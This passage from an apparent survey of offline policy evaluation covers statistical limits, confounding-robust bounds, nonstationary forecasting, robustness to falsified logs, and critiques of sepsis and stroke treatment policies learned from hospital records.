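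*Revealing After Overwriting* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reaches a steeper rate of $4^{H-1}$ with a similar design. In this design, the observations alone reveal the hidden state, without the baseline's later actions. With ten steps and 50,000 episodes, any estimator misses the new policy's value by more than 1/8 at least 37.5% of the time in one of the two candidate environments. Wang computed the exponent for both constructions and found that it shrank in proportion to the share of episodes that matched the new policy. Knowing that the environment was one of two candidates multiplied the exponent by only about four to five.

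Luo and colleagues also identify conditions that make the data requirement polynomial again. One sufficient condition is that the log contains a quantity with moderate variance whose average, after every possible history, equals the new policy's remaining value in the current hidden state. Reading the hidden state correctly on average over histories isn't enough. A more practical remedy is to measure the important fact before a later action erases it. If the sensor has an unknown bias, the analyst also needs some readings in situations where the right answer is known. With a fixed budget per episode for both kinds of reading, the number of episodes needed in their task no longer depends on the horizon.

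### Value functions that are linear in known features

The analyst might instead assume that $Q(s,a)$ is a weighted sum of a few known numbers, called features, that describe each state-action pair. The analyst then has only a few weights to learn, and the log can cover the features even if some actions are missing. Ruosong Wang, Dean Foster and Sham Kakade proved in 2020 that the number of episodes needed can still grow exponentially with the horizon, even if every policy's value function is linear in the features and the logged features vary in every direction.

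A simplified example with one feature shows how this happens. Only the new policy's value function has to be linear. At each of ten steps, the baseline's action has a feature value of 0.5 and the new policy's action has a feature value of 1, so the new policy's action is always worth twice as much as the baseline's. The baseline's action leads to the next step and earns nothing until the last step. The new policy's action ends the episode with a reward that does not appear in the log.

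The logged action at each step is worth half as much as the new action at that step and the same as the new action at the next step, so the new action's value halves with each step. If it is worth 1 at the first step, it is worth 1/512 at the tenth and final step, where the logged action earns 1/1,024 on average. In a second environment, all these values are zero. The new policy is worth 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, but the logs differ only in the average final reward, which is about 0.001 in the first and 0 in the second. If individual rewards are 1 or −1, telling the two environments apart takes on the order of a million episodes, and each extra step multiplies that number by four.

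Bellman completeness, the condition behind fitted Q-evaluation, rules this example out. It requires the fitted targets for the two actions to stay in a one-to-two ratio for any value function the previous round could produce. Here the ratio varies, because the logged action's target changes with that function while the new action's reward is fixed. Logging the new action even occasionally would also solve the problem, because the data would then show its reward of 1 at the first step.

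Steier warns that applying guarantees for linear features to any features a neural network has learned can give false confidence. The survey suggests fitting value functions on part of the data and checking whether their errors on the rest grow with the horizon. If they do, the linear form is probably wrong.

### Adding variation to the baseline

If the obstacle is what the baseline did, the most direct remedy is to change what it does before collecting more data. In the one-decision example, the certification exponent can be used to calculate how much data is then needed. For different shares of episodes in which the baseline takes the alternative, the table shows the minimum average number of episodes at $\delta = 0.05$ and how many of them try the alternative.

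| Share given to the alternative | Minimum episodes | Tries of the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | no number is enough | 0 |
| 1% | 15,000 | 150 |
| 5% | 3,100 | 157 |
| 10% | 1,650 | 165 |
| 50% | 590 | 296 |

Raising the share from 1% to 10% makes the log about nine times as informative per episode but hardly changes how many people receive the alternative before the test ends. At 50%, that number nearly doubles. If the alternative actually succeeded only 45% of the time, it would produce 0.05 fewer successes per person on average, or about 7.5 fewer over 150 people. A sound rule would then probably never certify the new policy, so the team has to decide in advance when to stop the test.

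For tasks with one decision and a reward of 0 or 1, Douglas and colleagues work out which baseline gives the most precise importance sampling estimate. If the designer knows the new policy and the success rate $\mu(a,x)$ of each action $a$ for each kind of user $x$, the best baseline is

$$\pi_b(a \mid x) \propto \pi_e(a \mid x)\sqrt{\mu(a,x)}.$$

It favours actions that the new policy takes often, especially those that often succeed, because rare, large weights on successes cause most of the noise.

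In one example from Douglas and colleagues, two items succeed 90% and 10% of the time, and the new policy shows the worse item 90% of the time. The best baseline shows the better item 25% of the time. Compared with running the new policy itself, it reduces the variance of the estimate by 24% and earns 0.30 per user during the trial instead of 0.18. They prove that the best baseline never gives a higher variance or earns less than the new policy. The advantage disappears if the new policy is deterministic, because the best baseline is then the new policy itself.

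These gains depend on knowing the success rates, but real designers only have estimates, and one who knew the exact rates would not need to evaluate anything. Douglas and colleagues show that using noisy estimates directly makes the result less precise, and they recommend pulling each estimate towards the average over actions. A designer who knows the new policy but nothing about the rewards protects best against the worst case by running the new policy. One who knows neither does best to choose evenly among all actions, although this is also the worst choice for users.

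For firms that can't deploy an optimal design, they suggest simple rules with an adjustable preference for promising items, such as choosing with equal probability among the top $k$. Such a rule can leave out some items that the new policy would show. When data are scarce, this can reduce the average squared error, because leaving out a rarely shown item removes more noise than it adds bias. It works less well for certification, because every omitted item then counts as a failure.

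In long tasks, the way the designer adds the variation also matters. If the baseline varies its actions independently at each step, few episodes match the new policy throughout. The designer could instead follow the new policy throughout a randomly chosen 10% of episodes. No importance weight would then exceed 10, however long the episodes are. But this would be a small live trial of the new policy, so in a hospital one patient in ten would receive a treatment plan that nobody has yet shown to be safe.

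## Guarantees when the data break the assumptions

A longer log reduces random error but can't correct an estimate that converges to the wrong number. If something unrecorded influenced the logged decisions, or the environment has since changed, the confidence bound tightens around that wrong number, and more data can make the safety test more likely to accept a harmful policy.

### Hidden causes

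Suppose half the patients in a one-decision task are mildly ill and half are severely ill. Doctors see the difference but don't record it, and they give the alternative treatment mostly to mild cases.

| | Mildly ill | Severely ill | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with the usual treatment | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Success with the alternative | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| How often doctors choose the alternative | 18% | 2% | 10% |

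The alternative is worse for every patient. The doctors' policy is worth 0.49, and a policy of always giving the alternative is worth 0.40. But 90% of the patients who received the alternative were mildly ill, so its success rate in the log is 64%. Importance sampling and fitted Q-evaluation both converge to 0.64. Under the normal approximation, the 95% lower bound is typically about 0.51 with 1,000 patients and 0.60 with 10,000. Both are above 0.49, so the safety test would usually accept the worse policy.

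An unmeasured confounder is an unrecorded factor that affects both the action and the outcome. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) notes that recording every relevant factor can be expensive or impossible.

*Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) recounts a well-known medical case that shows how large the effect can be. In an observational study by the Women's Health Initiative, women who took hormone replacement therapy had 40–50% less coronary heart disease. In the parallel randomised trial, heart disease rose so much among women given the hormones that the organisers stopped that part of the trial early. A common explanation is that women who chose the therapy also tended to exercise more and eat better, which the observational data didn't capture.

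### Limiting how strong a hidden cause can be

An analyst can't determine from the log how strong a hidden cause is. In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst instead assumes a limit on its strength and computes the worst value the new policy could have within that limit.

Let $p$ be the overall probability that the baseline takes an action in some recorded state. Let $p^*$ be the probability for people in that state who share the same prognosis, meaning the outcome that the action would produce for them. Kallus and Zhou use the marginal sensitivity model, which assumes that the odds differ by at most a factor $\Gamma$:

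$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \le \frac{p^*/(1-p^*)}{p/(1-p)} \le \Gamma.$$

With $\Gamma = 1$ there is no hidden cause. A larger $\Gamma$ allows each correct weight $1/p^*$ to lie anywhere in a range around the usual $1/p$:

$$1 + \frac{1}{\Gamma}\left(\frac1p - 1\right) \le \frac{1}{p^*} \le 1 + \Gamma\left(\frac1p - 1\right).$$

The worst case gives successes the lowest weights the log permits and failures the highest. In the example, the worst-case value of the alternative is 0.64 at $\Gamma = 1$, 0.58 at 1.2, 0.49 at 1.46 and 0.40 at 1.74. So the apparent improvement disappears once the analyst allows for a $\Gamma$ of 1.46. The actual confounding corresponds to 1.74, because doctors gave the alternative to 16% of the patients it would have helped and to 6% of the others. An analyst who assumed $\Gamma$ was at most 1.3 would still certify the worse policy, given enough data.

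Kallus and Zhou search for the policy whose improvement over a chosen baseline is largest in this worst case, an approach similar to the robust method of Petrik and colleagues. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy they find is worse than the baseline by at most a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, provided that $\Gamma$ is large enough and the baseline is among the policies searched.

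In a test of the robust method, policies were learned from data on 48,458 women in the hormone study and evaluated on data from 13,594 women in the trial. The outcome combined blood pressure with an invented benefit of treatment, which was set at different sizes. When the benefit was moderate, methods that ignored hidden confounding did worse than treating nobody, while the robust method did better than treating nobody for some values of $\Gamma$. When the benefit was large, the robust method treated too few women and did worse than a method that ignored confounding. The confounding in the experiment was real, but the results don't show which of these cases a real decision would fall into.

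The guarantee depends on choosing a suitable $\Gamma$. Kallus and Zhou suggest leaving out each recorded factor in turn and measuring how much the odds of treatment change. In the hormone data, omitting most factors changed the odds by no more than about 20%, and they judged that training with $\Gamma = 1.14$ gave adequate protection against confounding of up to 1.2. Age had a larger effect, so the chosen limit would be too low if a woman's unrecorded habits predicted her choice as well as her age did.

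Later work tightens the bounds but doesn't make $\Gamma$ easier to choose. Since doctors gave the alternative to 10% of patients, its correct weights must average 10. Kallus and Zhou's calculation doesn't enforce this, so at $\Gamma = 2$ it would give a worst-case value of 0.340, although the lowest value consistent with the log is 0.352. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for the tightest possible bound, which also replaces an unstable numerical search. The paper extends this to more than two treatments and to improvement over a baseline.

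In *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) also derive formulas for the worst-case value and the worst-case improvement. A policy that maximises worst-case improvement keeps the baseline's action wherever changing it could cause harm. As $\Gamma$ rises, the policy keeps the baseline's action for more patients, until it is the same as the baseline.

Steier advises trusting the estimate when the range of possible values is narrow and collecting more informative data when it is wide. But a narrow range is reassuring only if the assumed limit $\Gamma$ is realistic, because setting $\Gamma = 1$ always shrinks the range to a single number.

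### Hidden causes in long tasks

When a hidden cause affects every decision, the errors it introduces compound. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which half the patients will recover and half won't, regardless of treatment. Suppose that at each step, doctors treat the first group 55% of the time and the second group 45% of the time. The true value of always treating is 0.50, but importance sampling converges to 0.55 with one decision, 0.88 with ten and 0.98 with twenty. The estimate is too high because patients treated at every step are mostly those who would have recovered anyway.

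A simple lower bound corrects for this by dividing positive returns by $\Gamma$ once for each affected decision. Namkoong and colleagues define $\Gamma$ by comparing the odds of treatment between two groups of patients, so $\Gamma$ here is $(0.55/0.45)^2 \approx 1.49$. Over ten decisions, the correction divides the estimate by about 55, which leaves a valid lower bound of 0.016 that is too low to certify an improvement.

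Namkoong and colleagues get much tighter bounds by assuming that a hidden cause affects only one decision, which the analyst can identify. In their main example, unrecorded illnesses influence whether doctors give a sepsis patient antibiotics on arrival, after which the staff follow standard protocols based on recorded measurements. The log records how treated patients did, but not how untreated patients would have done with treatment. The method therefore predicts those missing outcomes pessimistically, using a regression that penalises overestimates $\Gamma$ times as heavily as underestimates.

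In a sepsis simulation of up to five steps with a true $\Gamma$ of 5, this method could show that giving antibiotics was better than withholding them for any assumed $\Gamma$ up to 5.6. The simple bound could do so only up to 1.75. In a simulation of language therapy for children with autism, standard evaluation ranked an adaptive treatment plan above a fixed one, although the adaptive plan was worse. With $\Gamma = 2$, the new bounds showed that a hidden cause could explain the whole apparent advantage. These results depend on no hidden cause affecting later decisions, which the log can't confirm. Namkoong and colleagues also found that beyond about ten steps, the policies overlapped too little for reliable estimates, even without more confounding.

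*Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (Bruns-Smith, 2022) shows that much depends on whether the hidden cause persists. An oil shock that affects a central bank's decision may be independent of the next shock. In that case, the recorded state still contains everything needed to predict the future under the new policy, and the analyst can compute a worst case one step at a time. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) relies on the same assumption for tasks with no fixed end. By contrast, a patient's poverty or undiagnosed chronic illness persists from visit to visit, so it affects each later outcome too.

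Bruns-Smith compared the two assumptions on four small tasks in which a hidden cause affected only the first decision. Namkoong and colleagues' bound is the one that allows for persistence.

| Task | Baseline's value | New policy, ignoring hidden causes | Lower bound if the cause is redrawn each step | Lower bound if it may persist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Graph | −0.18 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
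| Mountain Car | −18.2 | −15.7 | −16.0 | −64.5 |
| Grid | −0.50 | −0.36 | −0.41 | −2.39 |

The lower bound exceeds the baseline's value in three of the tasks when the cause is redrawn, but in only one when it persists. Part of this gap comes from different definitions of $\Gamma$. Even with identical values of $\Gamma$, however, the bounds for a persistent cause were unusable for Mountain Car and the grid.

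Bruns-Smith also tightens the bounds by limiting how strongly the hidden cause affects what happens next, as well as the decision. In the grid task, a limit of 2 on the odds of each transition kept the lower bound above the baseline even when $\Gamma$ was 10 and the cause affected every decision. A doctor who understands the disease may be able to justify such a limit. But the calculation still assumes that the cause is redrawn at each step, which Bruns-Smith considers unreasonable for most medical applications.

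### Action probabilities that nobody recorded

Even if the log includes everything the doctors considered, errors in their estimated action probabilities can make a worse policy pass the safety test. In the earlier case, the alternative succeeds 45% of the time and the baseline is worth 0.495. If the baseline takes the alternative 10% of the time but the analyst estimates 8%, each weight is 12.5 instead of 10, and the new policy's estimated value converges to 0.56. With about 4,000 episodes, this worse policy would pass a safety test based on the normal approximation about half the time.

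Because these errors multiply over an episode, a model that underestimates each probability by 1% would more than triple the weight of a 120-hour hospital stay. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but a model's errors for one kind of patient will often go in the same direction at every step. Weighted importance sampling removes errors that are the same for every episode, but not those that differ between patients.

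The model therefore needs to be well calibrated, meaning that when it predicts a 30% chance of an action, doctors take that action about 30% of the time. A model can be good at guessing the most likely action and still be poorly calibrated. *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) found that poorly calibrated models led to highly inaccurate evaluations even in a simple navigation task. In a medical task, the best calibrated model was one of the simplest, estimating each probability from what doctors had done in the most similar recorded cases. It also gave better evaluations than the alternatives.

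*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) measures these errors in a real deployment. The study reconstructed how a coaching system based on a language model had chosen its tools and conversational style. The average gap between predicted and actual frequencies was 0.157 for tools and 0.050 for style. If a tool's predicted frequency were 30% and its actual frequency 45.7%, the weight would be about 1.5 times too large after one turn and eight times too large after five such turns. The study evaluates each turn as a separate decision and doesn't claim an unbiased estimate of the value of whole conversations.

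One remedy is doubly robust estimation, which can tolerate a wrong model of the logging policy's action probabilities if the value function is right. *Doubly-Robust Off-Policy Evaluation with Estimated Logging Policy* (2024) presents a version for cases where the analyst must estimate both the probabilities and the value function. It accounts for the effect of estimating the probabilities, and when the probability model is correct, it has the lowest variance in its class for a long log. Its guarantee applies only to long logs, so it doesn't provide a bound that holds at every sample size.

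The analyst can also treat the estimated probability as uncertain and allow a range of weights, as in sensitivity analysis. In the example, the odds implied by 8% and 10% differ by a factor of 1.28, so a $\Gamma$ of 1.28 would cover the mistake. Allowing this range lowers the bound, and any hidden causes would require a larger $\Gamma$.

### Environments that change

A bound computed from a log can be correct for average performance over the logged period and still fail when the new policy is used later. Suppose a log covers ten months, during which the alternative treatment's success rate falls by two percentage points a month, from 69% to 51%, as bacteria become resistant. The usual treatment works 50% of the time throughout. The alternative's average success rate over the log is 60%, so with enough patients the bound would certify a switch. In the eleventh month, the alternative succeeds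 only 49% of the time, which is worse than the baseline, and its success rate continues to fall.

Discarding old data doesn't solve the problem. In the tenth month alone, the alternative still does slightly better than the baseline, and using only that month throws away 90% of the log.

Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, forecast the new policy's value instead. Their method works roughly as follows:

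1. Use importance sampling to estimate what the new policy would have earned in each past episode.
2. Fit a trend to these estimates over time and extend it into the period when the policy would be in use.
3. Estimate the uncertainty of the forecast with a wild bootstrap, which repeatedly flips the signs of the deviations from the trend at random and refits it.
4. Accept the policy only if the lower bound on its forecast value is high enough.

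In the example, a straight line fitted to the monthly estimates would correctly predict 49% on average, but the forecast is less precise than a simple average. If every month is equally noisy, predicting one month ahead with the line takes about 4.7 times as many episodes as estimating the ten-month average to the same precision, and predicting three months ahead takes 7.8 times as many. If the analyst allows the trend to curve, even a one-month forecast takes about 14 times as many.

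The method assumes that each policy's value changes smoothly, following a trend that the chosen functions of time can represent. A new hospital protocol or a new strain could abruptly break the trend, and no log from before the change would show it. The bootstrap is also only approximate for a finite log, so the method is semi-safe in the sense used earlier.

The forecast also assumes that the environment would change in the same way whichever policy is used. That is doubtful for bacterial resistance. The baseline gives the alternative drug to one patient in ten, while the new policy would give it to everyone, which could make resistance spread faster than it did in the log.

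### Faulty records

A log may also contain episodes that didn't happen as recorded, because of a broken sensor, a misread note or deliberate tampering. Ozisik and Thomas study the worst case, in which someone adds $k$ false episodes to a log of $n$ real ones to make a bad policy pass. Their analysis also applies to accidental errors, because a test that withstands the worst possible $k$ false episodes will withstand any other $k$.

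The most damaging false record combines the largest possible importance weight $b$ with the largest possible return, which is 1 after rescaling. The largest amount by which $k$ such records can raise the Hoeffding bound is at most

$$b\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2(n+k)}} + \frac{k}{n+k}\right).$$

The last term comes from the higher average. The difference between the square roots is much smaller and arises because false records make the log look longer, so the bound subtracts less. With 1,000 real episodes, $\delta = 0.05$ and one false record, the bound rises by about 0.01 if the largest weight is 10. If the largest weight is 1,000, it rises by about 1.02, which is more than the whole range of returns.

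Ozisik and Thomas tested this on a small grid task and a diabetes simulator. In each, they used 1,500 real episodes and a new policy that was about 0.07 worse than the baseline. With ordinary importance sampling, 49 false records were enough to make the worse policy pass in both tasks. With weighted importance sampling, one was enough, because a record with a huge weight can dominate the average.

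When the largest weight is enormous, the Hoeffding bound for ordinary importance sampling starts far below zero and would reject almost any policy. The 49 false records needed to push it above zero are therefore not evidence that the method is more reliable. The bound rises above zero once the number of false records, $k$, exceeds roughly $\sqrt{(n+k)\ln(1/\delta)/2}$, which is 48.2 here, whatever the largest weight is. This threshold grows only with the square root of the log's length, so in a log of 150,000 episodes, about 475 false records would be enough, or 0.3% of the total instead of 3%.

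Panacea, the repair that Ozisik and Thomas propose, caps every importance weight at a value $c$. The user states how many false records to allow for and the largest rise $\alpha$ that they may cause. Replacing $b$ with $c$ in the formula and setting it equal to $\alpha$ gives the cap. To keep the original guarantee despite the false records, the safety test must also require the new policy's bound to exceed the baseline's value by $\alpha$.

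With ordinary importance sampling and $\alpha = 0.1$, the worse policy never passed in either task, even with 150 false records. At $\alpha = 1$, it passed after 53 false records in the diabetes task and 55 in the grid, hardly more than without a cap. With weighted importance sampling and $\alpha = 0.01$, it passed the diabetes test after 65 false records instead of one, and never passed the grid test. These experiments gave Panacea the exact number of false records, which a real user would have to guess.

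Capping can also make real improvements impossible to certify. In the original two-action example, suppose the analyst has 1,000 real episodes and wants to limit the effect of ten false records to 0.01. The cap must then be about 1, which reduces the new policy's estimate from 0.60 to 0.06. A looser cap doesn't help, because with the full weight of 10, the ten records could raise the bound by about 0.10, which is more than the improvement of 0.09. A longer log doesn't help either if false records still make up 1% of it.

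Changing real records can be as harmful as adding false ones. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods*, Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2024) calculate how sensitive an estimate is to each logged state, then shift the most influential states to raise the estimate as much as possible. They report that changing 3–5% of the states caused errors of over 340% in a simulated HIV treatment task and over 100% in Mountain Car. However, the detailed results with matching error figures list the changed share as 1.0, which by the paper's definition means all of the states, so errors that large may not result from changing only 3–5%. Separate experiments that did change 5% still produced substantial errors in the HIV task and two others. The shifts could be as large as half the typical distance between two logged states.

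No estimator was robust in every task. In the HIV task, the weighted importance sampling estimate barely changed, while a method that fits a value function was off by several hundred per cent. In Mountain Car, the weighted estimate was off by 100% and the value-function method by less than 0.1%.

Random shifts of the same size caused no significant errors. But in the HIV and cancer tasks, Lobo and colleagues caused almost as much error by shifting randomly chosen states in the most harmful direction as by shifting the most influential states. A sensor that is consistently wrong in one direction may therefore distort an evaluation more than a noisy one.

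## Medical treatment policies judged from patient records

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is the standard test case for learning treatment policies from hospital records. Doctors give intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and adjust both for days, but nobody knows the best balance between them. Hospitals have detailed records of what doctors gave and who survived. But each record contains many decisions and only one outcome, and the doctors could see things the database leaves out.

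### The AI Clinician

In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained an agent on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care records from an American teaching hospital (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*). They used 17,083 admissions and divided each record into four-hour steps, covering up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis. A clustering algorithm assigned each step to one of 750 states based on 48 recorded variables. The agent chose among 25 actions, which combined five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor. The reward was 100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 otherwise.

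The team fitted a model of how patients moved between states and computed the best policy in that model. They did this 500 times with different clusterings, learning from 80% of the admissions and evaluating on the other 20%. They used weighted importance sampling and the bootstrap to compute a 95% lower bound on each policy's value, and kept the policy with the highest bound. Then they tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals, where the median estimate of its value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. The policy would have given vasopressors 30% of the time, while the doctors gave them 17% of the time.

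If we ignore discounting, a value of 84.5 corresponds to a mortality of about 8%, but 16.4% of these patients died in hospital. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to such advice, cites a similar estimate that sepsis treatment models could cut mortality from around 13% to around 5%.

As in any search, picking the highest of 500 lower bounds makes the chosen bound too optimistic. Testing the chosen policy on records from other hospitals corrects for that, but not for hidden causes, because doctors there also treated sicker patients more aggressively.

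As a second kind of evidence, Komorowski and colleagues reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the recommended ones and rose as the gap widened in either direction. Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's authors, showed that this pattern is very weak evidence for a policy. They plotted the same relationship for a policy learned from MIMIC-III, for random doses and for a policy of never treating anyone. All three graphs had the same U shape, and for vasopressors they were indistinguishable.

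The graph looks this way because the researchers divided the non-zero doses into levels that each hold a quarter of the doses given. A few patients receive very large doses, so all the levels except the top one are close to zero on the graph's scale. For most patients, the gap between the given and recommended doses is therefore roughly the dose the doctor gave. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so the graph mostly shows how ill the patients were.

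### Why a policy of withholding treatment can score well

*Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) pointed out that, oddly, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors in most of the original paper's 500 models. Gottesman and colleagues had found a similar result with a weighted estimator.

The error can be large. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 patients are mildly ill and 200 severely ill, and that doctors give drugs only to the severe cases. Of the mild cases, 95% survive. Of the severe cases, 50% survive with drugs and 20% would survive without them. Overall, 86% of patients survive under the doctors' policy, and 80% would survive under a policy of giving no drugs. But only the 800 mild cases match the no-drug policy, so weighted importance sampling estimates its survival rate as 95%.

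Learning a policy from the records can lead to the same mistake. Gottesman and colleagues found their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high organ failure scores. Nearly all such patients in the records received aggressive treatment, and many died. The records contained almost no evidence about leaving them untreated, so the algorithm could rate that option above treatments with known poor results.

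Jeter and colleagues trained their own version of the agent on 5,366 MIMIC-III patients, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors. Its estimated value was about 40, compared with 15 to 20 for the doctors. Yet it advised no treatment for one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours. Jeter and colleagues argued that an agent can avoid a bad score by choosing different treatments from the doctors in the hardest cases, since the estimate then excludes those patients' outcomes.

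In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that the estimator did evaluate the no-drug policy only on the healthiest patients. They argued that a bias towards untreated patients could not explain their own policy's score, because that policy gave more vasopressor than the doctors did.

That answers the narrower criticism but not the broader one. In the example, any policy that leaves mild cases untreated and does something unusual to severe ones gets the same 95%, whether it gives the severe cases too little treatment or far too much. An analyst would need to check whether the policy disagrees with doctors more often about sicker patients, by comparing the severity of the patients who receive most of the weight in the estimate with that of everyone else.

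The reply also noted that the agent could choose only among fairly common actions. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time. This restriction helps the fitted model because the data include examples of each action the agent can choose. It helps importance sampling much less, because that method needs whole courses of treatment to match. In the second set of hospitals, patients received roughly the recommended amount of fluid 36% of the time. If matches were independent from step to step, only about one 14-step stay in 1.6 million would match throughout, but the true share is higher because matches cluster within patients.

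As evidence that their model was accurate, Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy. Simulated mortality was 22.47%, and real mortality was 22.5%. This tests the model under the treatments it was fitted to, so it provides little evidence about how patients would fare under different ones.

Some of Komorowski and colleagues' objections to the critique were sound. Jeter and colleagues used different patients and a different model, so their attempt could not show whether the original results were reproducible. They also included only patients who received both drugs, which removed the decision of whether to treat at all. They sometimes wrote as if importance weights had shaped the agent's training, but Komorowski and colleagues used the weights only to evaluate the 500 policies and choose among them.

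In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues dismissed the example patient as an outlier. They thought external factors most probably explained why the doctors had tolerated very low blood pressure for more than ten hours. But if unrecorded circumstances affected the doctors' decisions for this patient, they may have affected decisions for others too, and the estimator assumes that they didn't.

Both sides agreed that the system was not ready to direct treatment. Komorowski and colleagues wrote that it was nowhere near ready and needed to be tested prospectively, on new patients.

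Gottesman and colleagues had already shown how little could be concluded from such estimates. On their sepsis data, unweighted estimators gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. A weighted doubly robust estimator rated the learned policy above the doctors' treatment decisions, but a weighted estimator that used no model of the environment gave a much wider range of values and showed no advantage.

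### A language model as the treatment policy

Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, also used MIMIC-III, with a newer kind of agent. They trained a language model to predict the doctors' next choice from a written list of the patient's measurements. Every four hours, the system draws eight suggestions from this model, and a separate value function trained on patient outcomes picks one. This is meant to keep the policy close to what doctors do while using information about which treatments worked. The system gives an exact probability for each of 25 actions, so the analyst can compute importance weights.

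They evaluated several policies on 500 patients whom they had kept out of training. Survival counted as 1 and death as −1, with discounting.

| Policy | Effective sample size | Doubly robust estimate | Fitted Q-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 500 | 0.667 | 0.567 |
| Language model with selection | 1.9 | 0.881 | 0.685 |
| Language model without training on doctors' choices | 2.1 | 0.181 | 0.308 |
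| Value-based neural network | 1.0 | −0.517 | 0.646 |
| Random actions | 1.0 | −1.498 | 0.395 |

The new policy beat the doctors by 0.214 on the doubly robust estimate (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300). But its effective sample size was 1.9, and a single patient accounted for two thirds of the total weight. The doctors' effective sample size is automatically 500, because the calculation compares a model of their behaviour with itself. Even a separate network trained only to imitate the doctors had an effective sample size of 2.5.

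Pei and colleagues computed the interval by resampling patients without refitting the models, so it leaves out the uncertainty from fitting them and looks more precise than it is. The estimate for random actions, −1.498, is below the lowest possible value of −1.

Pei and colleagues rely on agreement between the two estimators, which tend to fail in different ways. Only the language model with selection had a higher estimated value than the doctors under both. The value-based network's estimate was negative under one and higher than the doctors' under the other. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that both estimators use the same fitted value function.

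The estimated size of the gain also depends on the method. If lengths of stay remained the same, an estimate of 0.881 would correspond to a mortality of about 2%, and 0.685 to about 13%. The actual mortality was 15%. Fitted Q-evaluation also gives a value for the doctors' policy that corresponds to 19% mortality, an error of four percentage points on the only policy whose result is known. Its estimate of the new policy's improvement is about six points.

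In a second test, on 571 intensive care patients at Peking University Third Hospital, Pei and colleagues blended each policy with an estimate of the local doctors' behaviour until the weights passed a check for overlap. This greatly increased the effective sample size, but the estimated gain fell to 0.058 (interval −0.043 to 0.172). Random actions blended in the same way scored the same as the doctors. Blending any policy with the baseline brings the two closer together, which leaves a smaller difference to detect.

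Pei and colleagues describe their figures as retrospective estimates, not treatment effects or changes in mortality, and say that clinical use would first require a prospective evaluation.

### Prognosis hidden in the reward

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids extreme weights, but its estimates can still attribute differences in patients' prognosis to treatment. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied this problem in a South Korean stroke registry with 129,033 admissions to 20 hospitals. The main analysis used 44,894 patients admitted after national guidelines changed in 2018. For each patient, the agent chose one of six combinations of clot-preventing drugs and statins in the acute phase and again at discharge.

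The reward depended mainly on the modified Rankin Scale three months later, which measures disability from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). Rhee divided the score by 6 and reversed its sign, then added a penalty for death and a bonus for a very good recovery. With this reward, the learned policy appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0069 (p = 0.048). Adding a penalty for patients who got worse in the first 72 hours raised the apparent gain to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002).

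Rhee then removed the part of the reward that could be predicted when the patient arrived. A model predicted each patient's disability score from 743 facts known before treatment, and the new reward used only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. Rhee later adjusted the penalty for early worsening in the same way.

| Disability score | Penalty for early worsening | Estimated gain | 95% interval |
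|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | none | 0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.0140 |
| Unadjusted | unadjusted | 0.0101 | 0.0058 to 0.0145 |
| Adjusted | none | 0.0033 | −0.0011 to 0.0077 |
| Adjusted | unadjusted | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 |
| Adjusted | adjusted | 0.0025 | −0.0024 to 0.0075 |

With both parts adjusted, the gain was 0.0025 and no longer distinguishable from zero (p = 0.291). Even the largest estimate, 0.0101, equals only about 0.06 of a point on the disability scale, since one point is worth 0.167 in the units used here.

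Rhee calls the problem reward-embedded confounding. Disability after three months depends heavily on how severe the stroke was, and the prediction model explained 70% of the variation in disability. Doctors also choose treatments partly by severity. If the value function doesn't fully separate the effect of severity from the effect of treatment, a treatment given to patients with a good prognosis looks effective.

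Suppose two drugs, A and B, work equally well. The value function does not distinguish between two equally large groups of patients, one with an 80% chance of recovery and the other with a 40% chance. Doctors give drug A to 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, and drug B to everyone else. As a result, 72% of drug A's patients recover, compared with 48% of drug B's. Always giving A appears to raise the recovery rate from 60% to 72%, although it would change nothing. If the reward is recovery minus the chance of recovery predicted on arrival, both drugs have an average reward of zero and the false gain disappears.

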